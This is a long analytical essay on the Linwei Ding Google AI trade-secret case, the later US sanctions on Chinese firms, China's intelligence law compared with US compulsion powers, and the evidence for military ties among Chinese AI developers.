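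Google caught Ding after he uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. Later that month he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then found the earlier uploads and discovered that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge to make it look as though he was in the office. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

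### The charges and the refusal to dismiss them

At first prosecutors charged Ding only with trade-secret theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) had four counts under section 1832 (trade-secret theft) and none under section 1831 (economic espionage). In February 2025 a grand jury replaced it with a fourteen-count indictment, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secrets.

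The new indictment included three pieces of evidence about the Chinese government, all from the last weeks of 2023. A presentation for Zhisuan's staff and potential investors cited national policies that encouraged AI development. An internal memo described plans to sell services to government agencies and public universities. Ding had also prepared an application to a Shanghai talent plan, a state-sponsored scheme that offers money and other support to people who bring research to China. In the application, he promised to help the country reach an international standard of computing power.

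Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But in June he refused to dismiss the counts, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech companies* (2025). He said section 1831 does not require sponsorship or coordination by a foreign government, despite the word "espionage" in its title. His reading is broader than the one in the Ninth Circuit's commentary to its model jury instruction, although his court is in the Ninth Circuit.

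Ding also argued that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria rejected that argument too, because the section requires only that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

The judge thought the memo about government customers was enough for the charges to go to trial. But he found the idea that Ding wanted to advance China's AI goals "dubious", since Ding might only have been taking an opportunity that those goals created. Prosecutors would have to prove that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. A benefit only to China as a country would not be enough.

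### From fourteen convictions to seven

After an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. Prosecutors had argued that he meant to benefit two bodies controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom chips. In his closing argument, Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said that Ding had "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

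Ding then asked for an acquittal or a new trial. On 15 June Chhabria rejected his claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Two weeks later the judge upheld the seven theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had copied the secrets to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts.

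The theft and espionage counts concerned the same files and the same months. Their outcomes differed because a plan to enrich a private company satisfies section 1832, the theft statute, but not section 1831, the espionage statute.

### Why the date of Ding's intent mattered

Stealing a trade secret is economic espionage only if the thief intends or knows, at the time of the theft, that it will benefit a foreign government. If he first thinks of this benefit months later, he is guilty only of trade secret theft. Ding's copying and his approaches to the Chinese state were months apart.

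| Period | What Ding did with Google's secrets | Evidence of plans involving the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Copied them to his personal account | Not enough for a conviction, Chhabria ruled |
| September and October 2023 | Still had them | Signs that he wanted to work with state-controlled bodies |
| November 2023 | Promised investors that he could copy Google's platform | Presentation citing national AI policies |
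| December 2023 | Downloaded them to his own computer | Memo about selling to public bodies; talent-plan application |

Prosecutors tried to close this gap in two ways. First, they argued that the later evidence showed what Ding had been planning all along. At a hearing in May, prosecutor Casey Boome said it would be "remarkable" to find that no rational juror could draw this conclusion. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap" from Ding's dealings with state bodies in November to his intentions the previous spring.

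Their second argument was that Ding had committed the crime again in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he had applied, or was about to apply, to the talent plan. Chhabria did not see how moving stolen files to another device could be a new theft. He also told prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a new theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

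Prosecutors might have done better to charge Ding with possessing the secrets in December. Section 1831 also forbids knowingly possessing stolen trade secrets with the required intent, and Ding still had the files while Zhisuan was planning sales to public bodies. The indictment accused him of possession, but all fourteen counts covered a period that ended on 17 April 2023. Chhabria might have rejected a later possession charge too, since he thought the crime was already complete. Ding also uploaded new files on 2 December, but prosecutors did not base any count on them.

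In his August order, Chhabria wrote that nobody at trial had shown that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to officials. By late 2023 Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

That phrase leaves open whether a plan to sell to the government would have been enough if Ding had formed it in 2022. It probably would have been under Chhabria's June 2025 ruling, because a ministry that buys a supercomputer benefits from it even if the seller only wants money. But "make money off" could also mean that Ding hoped for subsidies and cared little about what officials got in return.

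Ding's disorganisation also helped him. The August order described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of this kind of intent. A detailed 2022 business plan listing government customers would have been far more damaging.

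The Second Circuit upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage. The evidence against him included an application for state funding, messages about officials, and agreements with state research bodies. Judge Chhabria found no comparable evidence from the months when Ding was copying Google's files.

### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. He ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Mint. Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* reports that prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the probation office for no more than six. Ding's lawyers wanted three months of home confinement. They said that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that Zhisuan was defunct and that he might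 have to leave the United States.

The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for what he now called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". That phrase is hard to reconcile with his earlier description, "disorganized and feeble". He may have meant that Ding copied the files methodically but had only vague plans for using them.

Without the espionage counts, Ding received a shorter sentence for taking AI secrets to China than the 18 months Anthony Levandowski received for taking self-driving car secrets to Uber, an American company. Ding's sentence was longer than the 120 days Xiaolang Zhang received for taking an Apple document before a planned move to Xpeng.

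By October the Justice Department was appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press, and Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The government's appeal may be less difficult than The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* suggests when it calls the standard demanding. The appeal judges will read the evidence in prosecutors' favour, as the Second Circuit did in Zheng's case. If they think a rational jury could have convicted Ding of espionage, they can restore the verdict without another trial.

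### A security threat in Washington, ordinary theft in court

Officials described the case as a matter of national security from the start. After the verdict, Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, said that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. That went further than the jury had, since jurors did not have to find that anyone in Beijing had asked Ding to do anything. Craig Missakian, the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco, linked the commercial aim to the security harm, accusing foreign interests of seeking an "unfair competitive advantage" while endangering national security.

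Unless the government wins its appeal, Ding's case is one of ordinary trade-secret theft. Neither the importance of the technology nor his plan to use it in China made the theft economic espionage. It belongs in the private commercial square of the grid from the 2015 pledge, beside the thefts by Levandowski and Xiaolang Zhang.

The Next Web argues that the ruling is awkward for the Justice Department, which has presented AI theft as a security matter rather than a commercial dispute. The ruling is awkward for the claim that Ding worked for Beijing, but Chhabria did not have to decide whether losing the secrets harmed American security.

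The judge decided only that prosecutors had not proved Ding's state of mind during one period beyond a reasonable doubt. He did not rule on what the Chinese state wanted. Chinese officials could have wanted Google's designs for companies, for the army or for both, and the evidence against Ding would have been the same, so even an espionage conviction would not have shown that China broke the pledge.

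### Sanctions on five Chinese entities

On 19 October 2026, two months after the acquittal, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023, which provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The department had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

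Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). They have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain dealings, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports.

The department was punishing companies for a connection to stolen secrets, so it did not have to convince a jury or prove that Ding meant to help China's government, the point on which the espionage counts had failed. Timing still mattered a little, because the law covers only thefts from 5 January 2023 onwards, and by then Ding had been copying files for more than seven months.

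State Department spokesman Tommy Pigott called trade-secret theft a threat to American "economic, foreign policy, and national security interests", according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). So American officials were again describing in security terms a theft that US courts had, for the moment, classified as private.

The case against MiraclePlus is weaker than the case against Zhisuan. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, set up the firm to continue the Chinese programme of Y Combinator, an American startup incubator, and it has since backed several well-known Chinese technology companies. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning of the sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Its denial may be consistent with the indictment, because Ding could have signed the agreement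 for the 7% stake without ever receiving the money. The State Department, however, says the firm did provide seed capital. Ding applied to MiraclePlus only after he had finished the uploads, so the firm is very unlikely to have commissioned them, though it could still have benefited from them.

China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and said the sanctions severely harmed the rights of Chinese businesses, the Associated Press reported. The ministry attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term research and investment, denied that stolen trade secrets had contributed, and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

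## Do laws that compel companies to help intelligence services make company theft state theft?

Laws that compel companies to help intelligence services do not by themselves make a company's theft a state's theft. They give a state access to what its companies hold, which may include a stolen model, but they don't show that the state ordered the theft or what anyone wanted the model for.

People who conclude that such laws make all company theft state theft usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, calls the law an announcement that Beijing would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. If that is right, no Chinese company can steal a frontier model privately, and the 2015 pledge's exemption for private theft never applies to Chinese companies.

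### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (English version quoted in Tanner, 2017, *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*). They must also keep secret what they learn about that work. Article 14 lets the civilian, police and military intelligence agencies demand such help when lawfully carrying out intelligence work.

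The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) lets intelligence agencies question people and retrieve relevant files (Article 16), and requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings (Article 17). They can also entrust work to companies and individuals (Article 12). Anyone who obstructs the agencies risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

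The law also sets limits. Article 8 requires intelligence work to be lawful, respect human rights and protect the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Officials must not exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets. Anyone may report violations, and the law forbids retaliation.

The law does not define "intelligence work". Article 2 lists the aims of such work, which are about as broad as the 2015 National Security Law's definition of national security and likewise include economic development. An agency that stole a model to help Chinese developers catch up could therefore claim to be doing intelligence work.

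JETRO's Japanese translation of China's National Intelligence Law, *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), updated in March 2026, lists only one amendment, from April 2018. In that amendment, the National People's Congress updated only the list of departments that help resettle people who have contributed to intelligence work, and left the duty to assist unchanged.

Other Chinese laws impose overlapping duties. The National Security Law of 2015 already required organisations to give security agencies "necessary support and assistance", according to WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state-security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes, though the agencies must first go through strict approval procedures.

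The revised *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to cover state secrets and other documents, data and materials related to national security. It requires people and organisations to provide evidence in spying investigations. That duty helps the state inspect what a company has, but it is weaker evidence that the state can send a company abroad to steal.

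### Rival readings of the duty

Tanner reads the intelligence law broadly. He finds no right to refuse a request and no procedure for suspending an improper one. The law also does not distinguish obstruction, which it punishes, from failing to help. In his view, earlier laws mainly required companies to guard against foreign spies, while this one requires them to support China's own intelligence gathering. An earlier draft named "enterprises" among those who had to assist. The final version does not, but Tanner doubts this helps companies much, because officials can approach their employees as citizens.

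American officials have also read China's security laws broadly. The US government's counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned that the laws might compel Chinese employees of American companies in China to assist Chinese intelligence.

The telecoms company Huawei argued for a narrower duty while governments were deciding whether to trust its equipment. It sent American regulators an opinion it had commissioned from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, according to the Financial Times. Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not oblige Huawei to put back doors in its equipment. Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister, acknowledged that organisations had to assist intelligence work, but said China asked its companies to obey local laws when abroad.

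Some foreign scholars have supported parts of this reading. Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who runs the website China Law Translate, has argued that the duty is narrower than critics think. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania filed a statement that largely backed Huawei, according to a note by Donald Clarke, another American scholar of Chinese law. The blog post *Huawei* reproduces the note.

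Huawei overstated its legal support, however. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that Huawei publicized a review by the law firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, although the firm stated in the review that it was not giving an opinion on Chinese law. Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary, which is a reason to treat that firm's opinion with caution, though it doesn't make the opinion wrong. Carlsson (2025) points out in *Kinas underrättelselag* that several Chinese security laws apply outside the country, so foreign operations may also be within Beijing's reach.

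Clarke rejected Zhong Lun's opinion. He considers China's lack of independent institutions a more basic problem than the wording of any law. In an email quoted in Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, he called the courts "an arm of the state" and said no Chinese institution could be independent of the Party's leadership. If intelligence officers demanded something that Article 8 forbids, a company would have no independent court to protect it.

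Clarke's argument is persuasive about what would happen if officials asked a company for help. But it makes the 2017 law less important, because the state could already put the same pressure on companies before the law. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) likewise describes the law as partly consolidating existing practices. If the state's power over companies is enough to make company theft state theft, then Sinovel's 2011 theft of wind-turbine software was also state theft, although American prosecutors did not charge it that way.

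### What the United States can compel

American agencies can also compel companies to help them, though mostly by handing over other people's communications and records. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. According to Grayer's *FISA* (2026), they can make companies give access to the internet's main cables and hand over messages from a particular email address.

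A special court that mostly sits in secret approves the surveillance programme each year, but it does not approve individual targets. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). A company can challenge a demand before the same court, which has 30 days to decide.

In April 2024 Congress expanded the range of companies that must help intelligence services. The new definition covers service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. It could include a data-centre operator that never reads its customers' messages. An AI developer that stores its users' conversations might have been covered even under the old definition.

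Section 702 expired in June 2026, but companies still have to comply. Existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Before the law expired, Congress had moved the deadline from 20 to 30 April (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026), and other short extensions followed. On 5 June, the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the House's renewal bill (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*).

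Congress had not renewed the section by 20 November. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some supporters wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he wanted the section renewed before companies started refusing to comply.

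The FBI can also demand customer records, but not the contents of messages, through national security letters, which don't need a judge's approval. It can usually forbid the company to reveal the letter. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if they store it abroad. Investigators use the act mainly in criminal cases and generally need a warrant for the contents of messages.

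The Defense Production Act of 1950 is different because it concerns what companies make. It lets the president require them to put defence orders ahead of other work.

| | China's intelligence law | Section 702 | National security letters | CLOUD Act | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Intelligence work, for almost any national interest | Foreign intelligence about foreigners abroad | Investigations of terrorism or foreign spying | Criminal investigations | National defence, including some emergencies |
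| **Judge's approval beforehand** | None in the text | For the yearly programme, not each target | No | Usually for message contents | No |
| **Secrecy** | Duty to keep intelligence work secret | Duty to keep the collection secret | Usually a ban on disclosure | A court can forbid disclosure | No general ban on disclosure |
| **How a company can object** | Complaint to the authorities | Challenge in the special court | Challenge in a federal court | Challenge in a federal court | Lawsuit in a federal court |
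| **The company's own technology** | Possibly, since the kind of help is open | Only help with collecting communications | No | No, only customers' data | Its products, but forced redesign is untested |

### Could a government demand the model itself?

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to open its technology to unrestricted military use or lose its contract, and US officials threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) explains that this could have meant forcing Anthropic to supply a model without its built-in safety limits. Joel Dodge, an industrial-policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

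Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon, which then labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*. A federal appeals court upheld the resulting ban on military contracts in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

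Hegseth demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, not possession of their weights. But unrestricted use would have let the military do much of what it could do with the weights, so the dispute is still the best available example of the American government trying to force an AI developer to change its product.

China's intelligence law is vaguer about technology. Article 17 allows officials to requisition buildings and communications equipment, which they must return and pay for using, but it does not mention software. An agency might use this power to take over a company's data centre and run a model there. The power to retrieve files in Article 16 could cover the model's weights, and Article 14 does not limit the kind of help an agency can demand, as long as the help is necessary.

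A company that had stolen a foreign model would have an especially weak case for refusing to help intelligence services, because Article 8 protects only legitimate rights and interests. The company would have no obvious legitimate interest in keeping stolen weights from the state.

### Access without an order

Suppose a private Chinese company steals an American model's weights in March so that it can sell a coding assistant. In June a state-security officer learns of the theft and demands a copy under Article 14. The state now has the weights, but the theft was private and commercial because the company chose the target and stole the weights three months before the officer's demand.

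Suppose the officer had told the company in February to steal the model. The theft would then be the state's, and the company might have obeyed because of Article 14. Outsiders could see the same thing in both cases, a stolen model held first by a company and later by an intelligence agency.

Investigators cannot use the law to tell the two cases apart, because it applied to the company in both. It also applies to every Chinese company that has never stolen anything. To show that the state was behind the theft, investigators would need evidence that differs between the cases, such as a message from February, a payment, or an officer's help with the break-in. The company's actual ties to the state could also help.

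Article 7 requires support for *state* intelligence work, so it is not a standing instruction that makes every company theft a state theft, even when no officer asks for it. A company that steals a model to win customers is not doing the state's work simply because the state might later want a copy. An executive might also steal without being asked, hoping to please officials, as Xiaoqing Zheng could have done under the Second Circuit's "volunteer spy" reasoning. That would be evidence of the executive's intent, but not of the government's.

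The duty of secrecy makes this harder to investigate. If the officer had made a request in February, the company would have had to keep quiet about it, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that nobody asked. An AI developer deciding how well to guard its weights can reasonably assume that anything a Chinese competitor steals may reach Chinese intelligence, whoever ordered the theft. But someone who accuses China of breaking the pledge needs to know who ordered it.

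The accuser also has to show that officials meant to help companies compete. An agency that demands a model under an intelligence law may want it for its own analysts or hackers, so the demand is, if anything, weak evidence of a security purpose. American officials who cite the law to treat every Chinese theft as state theft could therefore help Beijing's defence, because state theft is easier to describe as ordinary spying, which the pledge allows.

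The inference also does not fit well with a remark Judge Chhabria made when he acquitted Linwei Ding of economic espionage. He said nobody had shown that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Article 7 already applied to Chinese citizens and organisations, so if the duty to assist were enough to make them part of the state, no evidence of affiliation would have been needed.

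### When private conduct counts as a state's

International law has rules for deciding when a state is responsible for what private people do. The usual starting point is a set of articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely. Conduct can count as a state's under four of these rules:

- **State bodies (Article 4).** An army or intelligence service acts for the state.
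- **Delegated authority (Article 5).** A private body acts for the state when it is using governmental powers that the law has given it, such as a company running a prison.
- **Instructions, direction or control (Article 8).** People act for the state if they carry out its instructions, or if it directs or controls what they do.
- **Adoption (Article 11).** A state becomes responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

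A duty to assist does not satisfy any of these rules by itself. Having to obey the law does not make a private company a state body, and a company that hands over files is submitting to governmental authority rather than exercising it. If an agency used Article 12 of the intelligence law to entrust a company with stealing a model, the theft would be attributable to the state because the agency had instructed it. Investigators would still have to find evidence of those instructions.

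The control test is hard to meet. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice found in 1986 that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. But the court did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

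In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, overall control, to organised armed groups. The International Court of Justice kept to its stricter test in 2007. Under either test, the theft would not be attributed to a government that had never contacted the company, because the government would have had the power to direct the company but not used it.

If a state obtains a model after the theft, the most relevant rule is adoption, which makes a state responsible for conduct it acknowledges and adopts as its own. After Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the continuing occupation became Iran's responsibility once its leaders had endorsed it and decided to maintain it. A security service that quietly took a copy of a stolen model would have benefited from the theft but would not obviously have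 acknowledged it as its own act. In the example above, the officer's demand in June would probably not make the company's theft in March a state act.

A ministry that knowingly supported a theft would breach the pledge even if it did not control the operation. But a company's general duty to assist intelligence services does not prove that officials knew of its plan, so their knowledge would have to be established for each copying campaign.

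### Would the same inference reach American companies?

If a legal duty to assist made a company's theft a state theft, the rule would also apply to American companies. If an American AI developer stole the unpublished weights of a DeepSeek model, Beijing could describe the theft as a US government operation, because several laws allow the government to compel the developer to help. American officials would rightly ask for evidence that someone in the government had ordered it.

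Defenders of the inference can reply that American companies, unlike Chinese ones, have real ways to resist. Tanner draws this contrast, citing the many lawsuits that companies and foundations have brought over national security letters and other intelligence demands. In 2007 Yahoo challenged a surveillance demand under the law that preceded section 702, though it lost. Anthropic publicly refused a demand from the defence secretary and then fought the Pentagon in court. If Clarke is right about Chinese courts, a Chinese developer would have little chance of doing the same.

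American law also limits the purposes of spying more clearly than Chinese law does. A 2022 executive order barred intelligence agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. China's intelligence law has no comparable prohibition and lists economic development among its aims.

These restraints have gaps, as the surveillance court's secrecy and Anthropic's loss of military contracts show. Rao (2025), in *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking*, finds that China's newer security laws closely parallel American ones. But the comparison covers areas such as export controls, sanctions and investment screening, so it is weak evidence that the two countries' intelligence powers are alike.

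This difference in restraint makes a Chinese company more likely than an American one to give its government a stolen model on request. It does not make the Chinese government more responsible than the American one for the original theft, because courts and lawyers matter only once a government has asked for something. A Chinese company might steal a model without being ordered to, even if it could never refuse such an order, and an American company that could have refused might steal one because an official asked.

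## Who in China would receive a stolen model?

A Chinese agency that stole a frontier model could keep it to itself, but would probably need one of a few AI companies to make full use of it. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that China's most capable models come from commercial developers rather than the government. Some of these companies have close ties to the army, and others have almost none on the public record. Close ties make it more likely that the army would get the model too, but they are weak evidence of why the agency stole it.

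A Chinese company's "ties" to the state or army can mean state ownership, state funding, army contracts, army requests for its products, a place on a US blacklist, or an official's claim about it. A company can have one of these without the others. For example, a state-owned bank may sell nothing to the army, while a private software company may depend on army contracts.

| Company | Main public evidence of a tie | Evidence the other way |
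|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | A closely linked company won 20 army AI contracts in two years; US export blacklist since 2019 | iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in that company in 2021 |
| DeepSeek | Dozens of army requests for tools built on its models; US officials' claims of direct help | Private ownership and funding; anyone can download its models |
| Alibaba | Pentagon list since June 2026; a few army requests for its Qwen models | Mostly an online shopping and cloud business; it denies being a military company |
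| Tencent | Pentagon list since 2025 | Mostly a games and social media business; it wants to be off the list |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | US export blacklist since January 2025; money from state-backed investors | Private investors too; it says the listing has no factual basis |
| Moonshot | Little | Private investors; anyone can download its main models |
| MiniMax | Little | Most of its revenue comes from outside China |

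Moonshot and MiniMax may have undocumented ties to the army. McFaul and Bresnick name DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek among the developers whose models the army has requested, but say there were others.

### What does a US blacklist prove?

The Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine affiliated companies on its Entity List in January 2025. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials presume against granting one. The Federal Register notice (2025) gives one reason for listing all ten companies: they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It does not mention a contract, product or army unit.

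Officials can list a company if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against American security or foreign-policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. This is a far lower standard than prosecutors had to meet when they tried to prove that Linwei Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one.

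Zhipu called the decision baseless in a statement that Geopolitechs reproduced. The company grew out of research at Tsinghua University, and its investors have included Alibaba and Tencent, according to BusinessWorld. In March 2025, state-backed investors in Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan into the company. Chinese cities invest in many young companies because they want jobs and tax revenue, so this money is evidence of a tie to local government rather than to the army.

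Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a separate list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries) and removed 10, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The list now has 188 companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military*. Listed companies cannot get US defence contracts.

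Despite the list's name, section 1260H covers far more than companies that belong to the army or make weapons. The Pentagon can also list a company for contributing to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion, the policy of bringing the civilian and defence sectors closer together. Under the law, a research partnership with China's industry ministry or an address in a military-civil fusion zone can be enough. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese military* notes that the list now includes well-known private companies outside the traditional defence sector.

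The Pentagon has at times seemed unsure which companies belong on its list. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon posted a version that included Alibaba and Baidu in February 2026, then withdrew it within minutes without explanation. Several companies have contested their listings. Tencent has been seeking removal, and the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec says the Pentagon included it by mistake.

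Courts have ruled both ways on challenges to the list. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to block its listing on an earlier version. The Pentagon had relied largely on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from a state body. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025, when another judge found enough evidence that it contributed to China's defence industry. A listing can therefore rest on solid evidence or very little, and outsiders often cannot tell which, because the Pentagon publishes the names without a full account of the evidence.

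### The claims about DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known test of these distinctions because it is privately owned, yet American officials have made serious claims about it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it through a chain of partnerships and companies, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). High-Flyer, an investment firm that Liang also founded, provided $420 million of early funding and shared a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips.

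The House Select Committee on the CCP also found what it considers significant ties between DeepSeek and the Chinese state. DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied under a professor whose research includes drone swarms. The login page on DeepSeek's website contained links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though the committee acknowledged that the extent of any data transmission was unconfirmed. These facts are weak evidence that DeepSeek works for the army, because many companies operate in subsidised districts and a professor's research doesn't show what his former student's company does.

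In June 2025, Reuters quoted an anonymous senior State Department official as saying that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said this support went beyond letting the army use DeepSeek's public models and included technology services for army research institutions. According to the report, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and the defence industry. Reuters could not independently verify the records.

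In October a State Department spokesperson repeated the claim about willing support in a statement to Reuters, which put the department openly behind the claim but added no new evidence. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about its military work. The official may have had intelligence that the department could not publish. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek's staff worked with the army or the army's contractors only used DeepSeek's models.

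DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a Chinese army engineer can download a model and run it on the army's own computers without ever contacting the company. *The Select* (2025), a newsletter from the House Select Committee on the CCP, states that DeepSeek's tools helped Chinese military research institutes write code. That could be true even if DeepSeek had never heard of the institutes. Any other country's army, including the American one, could download the same weights.

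### What the procurement studies counted

Most independent evidence of the army's AI purchases comes from notices that it publishes to invite bids or announce winners. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has published several studies of them, including *Harnessed Lightning* and *China's Military AI Wish List*. The most useful on suppliers is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Other counts appear in *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the data company Datenna, and *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation. Reuters did its own review, which the Taipei Times carried in October 2025.

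| Source | What it counted | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, on equipment | AI-related equipment contracts | 343, from a sample of more than 66,000 records |
| McFaul and colleagues | Notices of AI-related contract awards, 2023–2024 | 2,857 notices and 1,560 winners |
| CSET, on the army's requests | Requests for proposals, 2023–2024 | Thousands |
| Datenna | Tenders containing Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligence", since 2020 | 1,617, from more than 850,000 records |
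| Cheung and Lau | Procurement documents from six months of 2025 that ask for tools based on DeepSeek | Dozens |
| Taipei Times (Reuters) | Army tenders from 2025 that name a particular model | 12 for DeepSeek, one for Alibaba's Qwen |

These figures cannot be added or compared directly, because some count requests, which show what the army wanted, and others count awards, which show which company it chose. The anonymous official's 150 mentions could include several in one document, and they covered the wider defence industry as well as the army. All the studies miss secret purchases, which probably matter most for a stolen model.

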